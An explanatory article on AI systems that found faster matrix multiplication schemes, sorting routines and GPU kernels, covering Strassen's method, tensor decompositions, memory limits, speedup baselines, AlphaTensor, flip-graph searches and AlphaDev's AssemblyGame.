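# Machine-discovered improvements to matrix multiplication, sorting and GPU kernels

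## How computers multiply matrices, sort lists and run kernels, and how a speedup is measured

A few short routines take up much of the computing time worldwide. They multiply grids of numbers, sort lists, and carry out the steps of a neural network on a graphics chip. Since 2022, several AI systems have searched for faster versions of these routines, and some of the results now run in everyday software. The time saved each time a routine runs is often small, but the routines run very often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) puts the use of basic algorithms such as sorting at trillions of times a day. Because the routines are used so much, human engineers had already worked on them for decades, and an AI system has to improve on the results of that work.

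### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. In a neural network, one matrix typically holds the learned weights and another holds the data passing through the network, so training or running the network consists largely of multiplying matrices.

The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. It multiplies the first number in the row by the first in the column, the second by the second, and so on, and adds up the results. For two matrices with n rows and n columns, each entry takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The product has n² entries, so computing all of them takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions. That is 8 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices, 64 for 4 × 4, and more than a billion for matrices with 1,024 rows. Doubling n requires eight times as many multiplications.

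Mathematicians long assumed that n³ multiplications were the fewest possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*, Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that 2 × 2 matrices need eight multiplications, but found that seven are enough. If the entries of each matrix are numbered row by row, with a₁ and a₂ in the top row of the first matrix and a₃ and a₄ in the bottom row, the schoolbook method gives c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃ and c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄. Strassen's method computes seven products and adds each to, or subtracts it from, one or two entries of the result. The table follows the layout in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2018), but its numbering starts at 1.

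| Product | Add to | Subtract from |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | c₁, c₄ | |
| m₂ = (a₃ + a₄) b₁ | c₃ | c₄ |
| m₃ = a₁ (b₂ − b₄) | c₂, c₄ | |
| m₄ = a₄ (b₃ − b₁) | c₁, c₃ | |
| m₅ = (a₁ + a₂) b₄ | c₂ | c₁ |
| m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | c₄ | |
| m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | c₁ | |

The quickest entry to check is c₂, which equals m₃ + m₅. This multiplies out to a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the schoolbook answer, a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. The other three entries can be checked in the same way, with more cancellation. Two years later, Shmuel Winograd proved that seven multiplications is the minimum, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* recounts.

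For single numbers, Strassen's scheme is a poor trade, because it saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of the schoolbook method's four. It is useful because it also works on blocks. Every product keeps the a's to the left of the b's, so each a and each b can itself be a matrix. To multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, the scheme splits each into four 2 × 2 blocks and computes seven block products. Each block product takes seven ordinary multiplications, so the total is 49 instead of 64. With k rounds of splitting, matrices of size n = 2ᵏ take 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds reduce the count from 1,074 million to 282 million.

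The extra additions matter less as the blocks grow, because adding two blocks takes one operation per entry, while multiplying them takes many. If a programmer applies Strassen's scheme once, to blocks with m rows, and multiplies the blocks by the schoolbook method, the total is 14m³ + 11m² multiplications and additions. Without Strassen's scheme, the total is 16m³ − 4m². Strassen's scheme therefore takes fewer operations when m is greater than 7.5, that is, for matrices with 16 or more rows.

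The argument from blocks applies to any scheme, however it was found. If a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with r multiplications, and its entries can be blocks, then applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks multiplies N × N matrices in about N^(log r / log n) operations. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, trace this rule back to Strassen. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that such methods can approach as the matrices grow without limit. It is at least 2, because writing down the answer takes N² steps, and at most 3, because the schoolbook method achieves that. In a preprint released in November 2026, OpenAI argued that ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the company says it has formalized the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

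An algorithm with a low exponent can still be slow in practice, because the exponent describes only how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The constant factor may be so large that the algorithm would be slower than the schoolbook method on any matrix that fits in a computer. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4, and calls it "galactic" for this reason. The schemes programmers can use are those for small fixed sizes, such as Strassen's.

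### Schemes as tensor decompositions

Researchers looking for a new small scheme use a more convenient form of the problem, because trying out products until the terms cancel would be hopeless. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) used this form for AlphaTensor, the first of the AI systems in this field.

A three-dimensional grid of numbers, or tensor, can record which products go where in a matrix multiplication. It has one position for each combination of an entry aᵢ, an entry bⱼ and an entry cₖ, with a 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ and a 0 if it does not. For 2 × 2 matrices there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and eight of them get a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method. The tensor does not depend on the numbers in the two matrices.

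Three lists of weights completely describe each multiplication in Strassen's scheme. List u gives how much of each a goes into the left factor, v gives how much of each b goes into the right factor, and w gives how much of the product goes into each c. For m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄, the lists are u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying every uᵢ by every vⱼ and every wₖ fills another 4 × 4 × 4 grid, known as a rank-one tensor. A scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up, cell by cell, to the tensor of the task.

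The layer of the grid for c₂ shows how the addition works. Only m₃ and m₅ contribute to it. The product m₃ places a 1 at (a₁, b₂) and a −1 at (a₁, b₄), while m₅ places a 1 at (a₁, b₄) and another at (a₂, b₄). The two entries at (a₁, b₄) cancel, leaving a 1 at (a₁, b₂) and a 1 at (a₂, b₄), as the formula for c₂ requires.

Each rank-one term stands for one multiplication, so the number of terms is the scheme's multiplication count. The rank of the tensor is the smallest possible number of terms. This form suits automatic search because a computer can check a proposed scheme exactly by adding up its terms. Finding the terms is harder than checking them. Computing the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, although fast methods for ordinary two-dimensional matrices have existed for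 two centuries. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, the minimum number of multiplications is unknown, and the best known scheme uses 23.

### Sorting short lists

A general sorting program repeatedly splits a long list until each piece holds only a few items, then sorts each piece with a fixed routine for exactly two, three, four or five items. A program that halves a list of a million items until no piece holds more than four ends up with 262,144 pieces and calls a short routine for each one. Removing an instruction from a short routine therefore saves that instruction every time the routine is called.

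Such a routine is short enough to read one machine instruction at a time. A processor works on numbers held in registers, a few dozen storage slots inside the processor. Each instruction loads a number from memory into a register, compares two registers, moves (copies) a number from one register to another, or stores a number back in memory. A routine can sort two items as follows.

1. Load the first item into register P and the second into register Q.
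2. Move a copy of P into a spare register R.
3. Compare P with Q.
4. If Q was the smaller, move Q into P.
5. If Q was the smaller, move R into Q.
6. Store P and then Q.

P now holds the smaller item and Q the larger. The routine takes eight instructions, counting both loads and both stores. Steps 4 and 5 use conditional moves, which the processor always executes but which take effect only if the comparison gave the required result. An ordinary "if" would instead send the processor to one of two places in the program. Modern processors predict the more likely place and begin work there before the comparison is finished, and they lose time whenever the prediction is wrong.

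Sorting a longer list takes a chain of such steps. Three items need three steps, which compare and swap the first and second items, then the second and third, then the first and second again. In a longer chain, an earlier comparison may already guarantee the outcome of a later move, which makes that move unnecessary. Human programmers can miss such cases because the saving depends on how a dozen or more instructions interact.

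### Kernels and the limits of a chip

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator. Thousands of threads execute it at once, each on its own part of the data. A kernel's running time depends on the arithmetic it performs and the data it moves between the chip's large, slow main memory and the small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units.

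Huang and colleagues worked on NVIDIA's Tesla V100, an older GPU. In single precision, where each number takes up four bytes, its peak rate is 15.67 trillion operations per second. Its main memory delivers 900 billion bytes per second. At these rates, the chip can perform about 17 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, or about 70 in the time it takes to fetch one number.

These two rates limit how fast any kernel can run. Adding two long lists of numbers, for example, requires reading two numbers and writing one for each addition, or twelve bytes per operation. At 900 billion bytes per second, the chip can do at most 75 billion additions per second, about half of one percent of its peak. Rewriting the kernel cannot raise that limit as long as the data has to move to and from memory. Engineers call such a kernel memory-bound. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices is instead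 limited by arithmetic, provided that the kernel does not fetch the same numbers over and over. The 137 billion operations take at least 8.8 milliseconds at the peak rate, while reading both matrices once and writing the result once takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

A naive kernel that fetches two numbers from main memory for every multiplication and the addition that follows moves eight bytes for two operations, and runs at under 2% of the peak. The fast memories cannot hold whole matrices of this size, so programmers cut the product into blocks that fit, a technique called tiling. To compute a tile of the result with 128 rows and 128 columns, the kernel repeatedly loads 128 numbers from the first matrix and 128 from the second, and multiplies each number in the first group by each in the second. Those 256 numbers, or 1,024 bytes, are used in 16,384 multiplications and as many additions. That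 makes 32 operations per byte, more than the 17 the chip needs to reach its peak. A 16 × 16 tile yields only 4 operations per byte, so memory becomes the bottleneck again.

Larger tiles also have drawbacks. The running totals for a tile have to stay in registers, which are scarce, and a large tile can leave much of the chip idle. The V100, for example, has 80 processors, but a result of 512 × 512 entries contains only sixteen tiles of 128 × 128. CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of building blocks for matrix kernels, therefore offers six sets of tile sizes for different shapes of matrix. The choice of tile, the order of loads and the division of work among threads allow a very large number of possible kernels for the same operation, and the later AI systems search through these kernels.

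Fusing kernels is the other common way to save memory traffic. A layer of a neural network may multiply by the weights, add a constant to each entry, and replace negative numbers with zero. Three separate kernels would write each entry to main memory three times and read it back twice. A fused kernel keeps the entry in a register through all three steps and writes it once.

Memory traffic also explains why Strassen's algorithm has saved less time than its operation count suggests. Adding blocks, such as a₁ + a₄, requires extra reading and writing. The method needs fewer operations from 16 rows upward, but *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier versions for ordinary processors and GPUs that became faster than standard multiplication only at sizes between 896 and 20,000 rows. Huang and colleagues reduced the extra memory traffic by fusing the additions with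 other steps. Their kernel adds blocks while it copies tiles into fast memory, and it adds each finished product to the right places in the result directly from the registers. One round of Strassen then ran up to 1.11 times as fast as NVIDIA's standard routine, with gains from 1,536 rows upward. By multiplication count, the largest possible speedup from one round is 8/7, or 1.14. Two rounds reached 1.19 out of a possible 1.31, and only from 7,680 rows. Rounding errors also grow with each round, so programmers stop after a few.

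Even these gains apply only to single precision. The V100 also has Tensor Cores, units that only multiply small matrices in lower precision. They reach 125 trillion operations per second, eight times the ordinary rate, but use the same memory, so the time lost to extra memory traffic could have been used for about eight times as much arithmetic. Neural networks mostly run on units of this kind, which is one reason to be cautious about predicting faster AI from a lower multiplication count.

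Few people who build neural networks write kernels themselves. They rely on layers of software, and six names recur in the cases that follow:

- CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and programmers write CUDA kernels in a form of C++.
- cuBLAS is NVIDIA's library of ready-made, heavily tuned kernels for matrix products and related operations.
- PyTorch is a widely used Python library for neural networks, which by default runs the operations one after another with ready-made kernels.
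- Triton is a Python-like language in which the programmer describes the work on a tile and a compiler divides it among the threads.
- JAX is Google's Python library for numerical computing and neural networks.
- XLA is the compiler behind JAX, which fuses operations and produces code for GPUs and for Google's own accelerators, the TPUs.

### Baselines and Amdahl's law

A speedup is the running time of the existing code, called the baseline, divided by the running time of the new code. A speedup of 1.25× means the new code does 25% more work in the same time, or the same work in 20% less time. The figure can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline.

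Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds, including 20 in one kernel, and an AI system finds a version of that kernel that takes 16 milliseconds. The speedup over the kernel in use is 20/16, or 1.25×. If an untuned version of the kernel would take 80 milliseconds, the speedup over that baseline is 5×. Both figures are correct, but the training run never used the untuned version, so the new kernel only shortens each step from 100 milliseconds to 96.

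Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole run. If a routine takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total time is 1 − f + f/s times the old. In the example, f is 0.2 and s is 1.25, so the new total is 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96 of the old. Each step now takes 96 milliseconds, and the end-to-end gain, the saving on the whole job, is 4%. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the step would still last 80 milliseconds, so work on this kernel alone can never make the run more than 1.25 times as fast.

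A measured speedup also holds only for the chip, matrix sizes and number format used in the test. Huang and colleagues' 1.11× is the best case over a range of sizes, and below 1,536 rows their method is no faster than the routine it replaces. A kernel that switches to lower precision without reporting it will run faster but give less accurate results. Testers have to allow some difference in results, because changing the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum even in a correct kernel. If they allow too much, faulty kernels will pass. Tests can also mistime a kernel, because a GPU works separately from the main processor that sends it tasks, and a careless test may stop the clock when the task is sent rather than when it finishes.

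A chip's peak arithmetic speed provides a rough check on reported timings. If someone reports that a single-precision kernel on a V100 multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the schoolbook method in 5 milliseconds, the report must be wrong, because the arithmetic alone takes 8.8 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

### Automated search before 2022

Programs that search for faster programs are much older than the AI systems of this decade. In 1987 the computer scientist Alexia Massalin coined the term superoptimizer for a program that looks for the best possible sequence of machine instructions for a task, whereas an ordinary compiler only improves the sequence it has. The simplest superoptimizer tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gives the right results. This works only for very short programs, because 50 possible instructions give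 about 300 million sequences of length five and nearly 10¹⁷ of length ten. In automatic tuning, or autotuning, a person writes the general form of a kernel but leaves some choices open, such as the tile size, and a program times the variants on the actual machine and keeps the fastest. The linear algebra library ATLAS did this in the late 1990s. Searches for matrix multiplication schemes also go back decades. Fawzi and colleagues list attempts by hand, by numerical optimization and by combinatorial search, many of which relied on human-designed rules of thumb to narrow the possibilities.

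## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a single-player game

AlphaTensor uses a trained neural network in place of the rules of thumb that guided earlier searches. Fawzi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published it in October 2022. They based it on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero needs a game with fixed rules and a score, so the researchers turned the search for a multiplication scheme into a single-player game called TensorGame.

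### The rules of TensorGame

The game starts with the tensor of a matrix multiplication, a grid that has a 1 wherever a product aᵢbⱼ belongs in an entry cₖ. On each move, the player chooses three lists of weights, u, v and w, which describe one multiplication, and the game subtracts the rank-one tensor of that multiplication from the grid. The player tries to bring every cell to zero in as few moves as possible. Each move lowers the score by one point, so a finished game with a score of −49 gives a scheme with 49 multiplications. The scheme is guaranteed to be correct because the subtracted tensors add up to the original one.

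For 2 × 2 matrices, the schoolbook method clears one of the eight 1s with each move and scores −8. Strassen's scheme scores −7, but its first moves seem to lead away from the goal. A player might begin with m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄), which the scheme adds to c₂ and c₄. The tensor of m₃ has four nonzero cells, but only one, at (a₁, b₂, c₂), coincides with a 1 in the grid. Subtracting the tensor clears that cell but makes three zero cells nonzero, so the grid has ten nonzero cells instead of eight. Later moves clear the extra cells. A player who always tried to clear as many cells as possible would never choose m₃ and would end up with the schoolbook method.

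TensorGame also has far more possible moves than chess or Go, where a player chooses among hundreds at most. AlphaTensor chooses each weight from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a move for 4 × 4 matrices consists of 48 weights, which allows 5⁴⁸ combinations, or more than 10³³. Whole-number weights keep every scheme exact, whereas numerical optimization tends to produce schemes that are only approximately correct, but AlphaTensor can miss good schemes that need other weights, such as fractions. A game stops after 125 moves even if the grid is not empty, and the player then loses extra points based on an estimate of how many more terms the rest of the grid would need.

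### How AlphaTensor learned to play

The neural network receives the current grid and returns a sample of promising moves and a prediction of the final score. A tree search tries some of these moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and continues from there, mostly along the branches with the best predictions. It follows 200 such lines of play before each move early in training, and 800 later on. AlphaTensor then picks one of the moves the search explored most. The search uses optimistic predictions, averaging only the top quarter of the network's estimates of the final score, because one excellent game matters more here than a good average. After each game, training adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search explored most and to predict the score more accurately.

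An untrained network fails almost every game, so the researchers gave it solved examples. Because adding up terms is much easier than finding them, they generated 5 million sets of random terms, added up each set, and trained the network to recover the terms from the sum. These examples made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25% after that. The random tensors look quite different from those of matrix multiplication, but training on both kinds worked much better than training on either alone.

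The researchers also had AlphaTensor attempt the same task in about 100,000 randomly chosen bases. For example, a matrix with entries a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ can be recorded as a₁ + a₂, a₂, a₃ and a₄, because subtraction recovers a₁. Changing the basis gives a different grid with the same rank, and a solution for the new grid converts back into a solution for the original. AlphaTensor therefore had to succeed in only one basis, and a scheme that is hard to reach with small weights in one basis may be easy to reach in another.

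A single network trained on all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5 together. Training took about a week on 64 TPU cores, while 1,600 copies of the program, called actors, played games on other TPUs.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much each part of the design contributed by removing one at a time and repeating the search for 4 × 4 schemes in ordinary arithmetic. The complete system found a scheme with 49 multiplications. Without the random changes of basis, its best scheme needed 58. A network trained only on the synthetic examples, and not on its own games, reached 60, and one trained without the synthetic examples reached 64, the same as the schoolbook method. Training on all sizes instead of only 4 × 4 matrices also helped, reducing the count for 4 × 4 schemes from 49 to 47 in arithmetic modulo 2.

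### Multiplication counts

AlphaTensor's scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 received the most attention. It uses 47 multiplications, the first improvement since 1969 on the 49 needed by two rounds of Strassen's method. AlphaTensor also reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76, but only matched the existing records of 49 for 4 × 4 matrices and 98 for 5 × 5 matrices.

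AlphaTensor also found many different schemes for the same size, including more than 14,000 for 4 × 4 matrices that use 49 multiplications and can't be converted into one another by a change of basis or reordering. By combining small schemes, the researchers improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes, with up to 12 rows or columns. For example, they reduced the number of multiplications for a 5 × 8 matrix times an 8 × 10 matrix from 291 to 287. The method splits each matrix into four blocks, with three rows in the upper blocks of the first matrix and two in the lower ones, and applies Strassen's scheme to the blocks. Four of the seven products, m₁, m₃, m₅ and m₇, multiply a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix, which takes 47 multiplications with a scheme AlphaTensor found. The other three need only two rows and take 33 multiplications each, so the total is 4 × 47 + 3 × 33 = 287.

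The researchers also had AlphaTensor search for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small matrices, turned it into a general algorithm, and proved that the algorithm works for every size n. The algorithm uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods for large n.

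The record for 4 × 4 matrices holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the numbers are just 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. There, a scheme is correct if its terms add up to an odd number in every cell where the tensor has a 1 and to an even number everywhere else. In ordinary arithmetic, the sums must be exactly 1 and exactly 0. If two terms both put a 1 in a cell that should be 0, they cancel modulo 2, but with ordinary numbers one of them would have to be −1. The cells of a term don't have independent signs, because each cell is the product of three weights. Changing the sign of one weight flips every cell that depends on it, so a change that repairs one cell can spoil another.

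Fawzi and colleagues tried to make their schemes work with ordinary numbers by giving each 1 a plus or minus sign. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. It proved that no choice of signs works for their 47-multiplication schemes or for their 96-multiplication schemes for 5 × 5 matrices. Other 47-multiplication schemes that work with ordinary numbers may still exist. Neural networks compute with ordinary numbers, so AlphaTensor's best-known result cannot speed them up. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, found a scheme with 48 multiplications for complex numbers, which include the ordinary ones.

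### Optimizing for running time

A lower multiplication count does not guarantee a shorter running time, so Fawzi and colleagues ran a second experiment that rewarded AlphaTensor for speed. The task was to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each divided into a 4 × 4 grid of 2,048 × 2,048 blocks. The scheme determined how to combine the blocks, and the standard routine multiplied them. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct scheme, a server translated it into JAX code, compiled it and timed it on the target chip. The reward rose with the ratio of two-level Strassen's running time to the new scheme's. The researchers introduced this reward only late in training, once AlphaTensor was finding schemes with few enough multiplications to compete.

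In repeated measurements on the V100 GPU, the speed advantage of a single AlphaTensor scheme over two-level Strassen ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the GPU changes its clock speed while it works. The researchers reduced the error by timing two-level Strassen immediately after each new scheme, so that both ran at about the same clock speed, and by timing the most promising schemes on up to 17 servers. For the final V100 results, they fixed the clock speed.

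The table gives the results for a TPU v2, with the chip's standard matrix multiplication as the baseline.

| Rows and columns | Two-level Strassen | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.066× | 1.103× | 1.090× |
| 10,240 | 1.090× | 1.124× | 1.119× |
| 12,288 | 1.089× | 1.139× | 1.130× |
| 14,336 | 1.092× | 1.134× | 1.130× |
| 16,384 | 1.072× | 1.112× | 1.135× |
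| 18,432 | 1.069× | 1.123× | 1.143× |
| 20,480 | 1.084× | 1.139× | 1.158× |

For matrices with 8,192 rows, AlphaTensor's scheme was about 10% faster than the standard routine, but only about 3.5% faster than two-level Strassen. At 16,384 rows, the scheme tuned for that size was about 6% faster than two-level Strassen. On the V100, in single precision, two-level Strassen was about 4% faster than NVIDIA's standard routine, and AlphaTensor's scheme was faster than both.

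AlphaTensor's fast scheme has the same theoretical complexity as two-level Strassen and uses more additions, but it runs faster because of how the compiler handles those additions. At the V100's peak rates, multiplying two blocks with 2,048 rows takes about 1.1 milliseconds, and adding them takes about 0.06 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving data. Two-level Strassen saves 15 of the 64 block multiplications, or about 16 milliseconds, but its 198 block additions would take about 11 milliseconds if each ran as a separate kernel. JAX's compiler, XLA, can avoid some of that time by fusing some additions with neighbouring operations. AlphaTensor found schemes whose additions XLA could fuse well, which saved more time than the extra additions took. It had no information about the chip or the compiler other than the measured run times.

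This also makes the schemes specific to one setup. When the researchers ran the GPU scheme on the TPU and the TPU scheme on the GPU, each did worse than the scheme tuned for that chip. The paper does not isolate the cause. The two chips differ in the balance between arithmetic and memory speed, and the tests used four bytes per number on the GPU but two on the TPU. A compiler may also group additions differently for each chip.

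The test favoured the new schemes by leaving out the time for cutting the matrices into blocks and putting the result together. The researchers' reason was that a hand-written kernel could avoid almost all of this time. They also acknowledged that an expert could often write faster code than JAX generates. The hand-written V100 kernel of Huang and colleagues supports this, since its best result for two rounds of Strassen was 1.19×, compared with 1.04× in the DeepMind test. The matrix sizes may not match, but implementing the old scheme carefully appears to help at least as much as switching to a new one.

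Rounding errors could be another drawback. Fawzi and colleagues calculated a factor that bounds error growth in each of their 49-multiplication schemes for 4 × 4 matrices. It ranged from 136 to 1,046, compared with 144 for two-level Strassen. A few of the schemes are therefore slightly more accurate in the worst case, but others could be much less accurate. AlphaTensor's reward did not account for accuracy.

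### Flip graphs: searching without a neural network

Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), two mathematicians at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, improved one of its records. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, gives a scheme for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications instead of 96. The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's scheme and changed it step by step until they could remove a multiplication. They also applied the technique to the schoolbook method and found a new 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices.

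Two months later, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) explained the technique. Its basic step is the flip, which rewrites two multiplications that share a factor. For example, the schoolbook method adds a₁b₁ to c₁ and a₁b₂ to c₂, and both products contain a₁. A flip replaces the first product with a₁(b₁ + b₂), still added to c₁. This adds an unwanted a₁b₂ to c₁, so the second product, a₁b₂, must now be subtracted from c₁ as well as added to c₂. The scheme is still correct and has the same number of multiplications, but one of them now has the factor b₁ + b₂, which it may share with a multiplication elsewhere in the scheme.

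Flips become useful when they make a reduction possible, which removes a multiplication. *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication* (Chen and Kauers, 2025) derives Karatsuba's method this way. The method is a well-known shortcut for multiplying polynomials that also works for long numbers. Multiplying a number with digits p, q by one with digits x, y takes four multiplications with the schoolbook method (px, py, qx and qy). Two flips and one reduction bring this down to three.

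| Stage | Multiplications and where they go |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | px to the hundreds; py to the tens; qx to the tens; qy to the ones |
| After two flips | px to the hundreds and, with a minus sign, to the tens; p(x + y) to the tens; q(x + y) to the tens; qy to the ones and, with a minus sign, to the tens |
| After the reduction | px and qy as before; (p + q)(x + y) to the tens |

The first flip uses px and py, which share p, and the second uses qx and qy, which share q. Afterwards two products have the factor x + y and are added to the same place, so a single multiplication can replace them. For 23 × 41, the three products are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and 5 × 5 = 25. The tens are 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943.

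Kauers and Moosbauer treat every correct scheme as a point in a network, the flip graph, and link two schemes when a flip or a reduction turns one into the other. Their program walks through this graph at random, making a reduction when one is available and a random flip otherwise. It works modulo 2, because multiplications are more likely to share a factor when there are only two possible weights. Strassen's scheme is eight steps away from the schoolbook method. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps got from 27 multiplications down to 23, the record since 1976, but none reached 22. A walk of 100 million steps takes minutes and needs almost no memory. For larger matrices, the program collects thousands of schemes with a given number of multiplications and starts new walks from all of them.

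The next table compares the best multiplication counts.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
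| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Kauers and Moosbauer obtained the results for ordinary arithmetic using Hensel lifting, which extends a scheme that is correct modulo 2 to one that is correct modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until the weights can be read as whole numbers or fractions. Each step only requires solving a system of linear equations, and if the system has no solution, the scheme cannot be extended. This test is more thorough than DeepMind's, which allowed only plus and minus signs. The flip-graph search had produced more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, and every one failed at the first step, from modulo 2 to modulo 4. A 47-multiplication scheme for ordinary numbers may still exist, but none of these schemes can be lifted to one.

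Later programs search flip graphs much faster. The program described in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) takes more than a billion steps per second on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Starting from the schoolbook method, it found a 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices in all ten test runs, after 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor's training took a week on far more hardware, although the H200 is a newer chip and AlphaTensor was learning many sizes at once. Medley and colleagues also reduced the number of multiplications for 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 to 245. Other researchers set the current record of 93 for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 by searching only symmetric schemes.

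Ordinary computers are enough for many new records. In *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, Perminov (2026) used a laptop and a desktop to improve the counts for 207 of the 680 sizes with between 2 and 16 rows or columns. About a tenth of these improvements came directly from the flip-graph search, and the rest came from combining schemes, much as DeepMind had done for its larger sizes. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports improvements for 79 sizes, found on a laptop and workstations. They include a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 by 4 × 10 matrices that has a lower exponent than Strassen's.

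Learning is therefore unnecessary for finding schemes with few multiplications, at least at these sizes. The choice of moves explains much of the difference. A flip turns one correct scheme into another, so a random walk always has a valid scheme and only needs to find a reduction. In TensorGame, a player has no scheme until the last cell reaches zero, so it needs guidance on which unfinished grids are promising. AlphaTensor's network provides that guidance, which is why the system did so badly when the researchers removed parts of its training.

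AlphaTensor still contributed to the early flip-graph results. Working modulo 2, Kauers and Moosbauer got no lower than 97 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices when they started from the schoolbook method. They reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme. AlphaTensor can also optimize for goals other than fewer multiplications, such as running time on a particular chip, because its reward can be anything a computer can measure. The flip-graph searches described here aim only for fewer multiplications, and Medley and colleagues leave the search for schemes that run fast on particular hardware to future work.

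## AlphaDev: shorter sorting routines in machine code

DeepMind used a similar game to search for faster sorting routines. Mankowitz and colleagues published the system, AlphaDev, in June 2023. Like AlphaTensor, it is based on AlphaZero, but each of its moves adds a machine instruction to a program. The researchers focused on the short routines that general sorting programs call to sort three, four or five items.

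### AssemblyGame

The game is named after assembly language, the readable form of machine code. The player starts with an empty program and appends one instruction per turn, such as a load, a comparison or a conditional move. The program so far then runs on a fixed set of test lists. The game's state is the program and the contents of the registers and memory after these runs.

The reward depends on correctness and speed. For correctness, the game compares the program's output with the sorted lists. For speed, it either subtracts points for every instruction or uses the program's measured running time (latency). The game stops after a limited number of moves. One wrong instruction can spoil an otherwise correct program, so good programs are hard to find by chance.

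As in AlphaTensor, a neural network guides a tree search. One part of the network processes the instructions, and another processes the registers and memory. The network predicts correctness and latency separately. The search uses the predicted latency, so AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The researchers also ruled out some useless moves, such as two comparisons in a row, where the second would overwrite the first one's result. Training took at most two days on up to 16 TPU cores, while up to 512 actors played games on other TPUs.

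Testing can prove that one of these routines is correct, even though there are far too many possible lists to try. A routine that only copies and compares numbers does the same thing for 1, 3, 2 as for 10, 500, 70, because both lists have their smallest item first, largest second and middle one last. Therefore, one test for each possible order, including orders with ties, covers every list. Three items have 13 such orders, four have 75 and five have 541, and Mankowitz and colleagues tested all of them.

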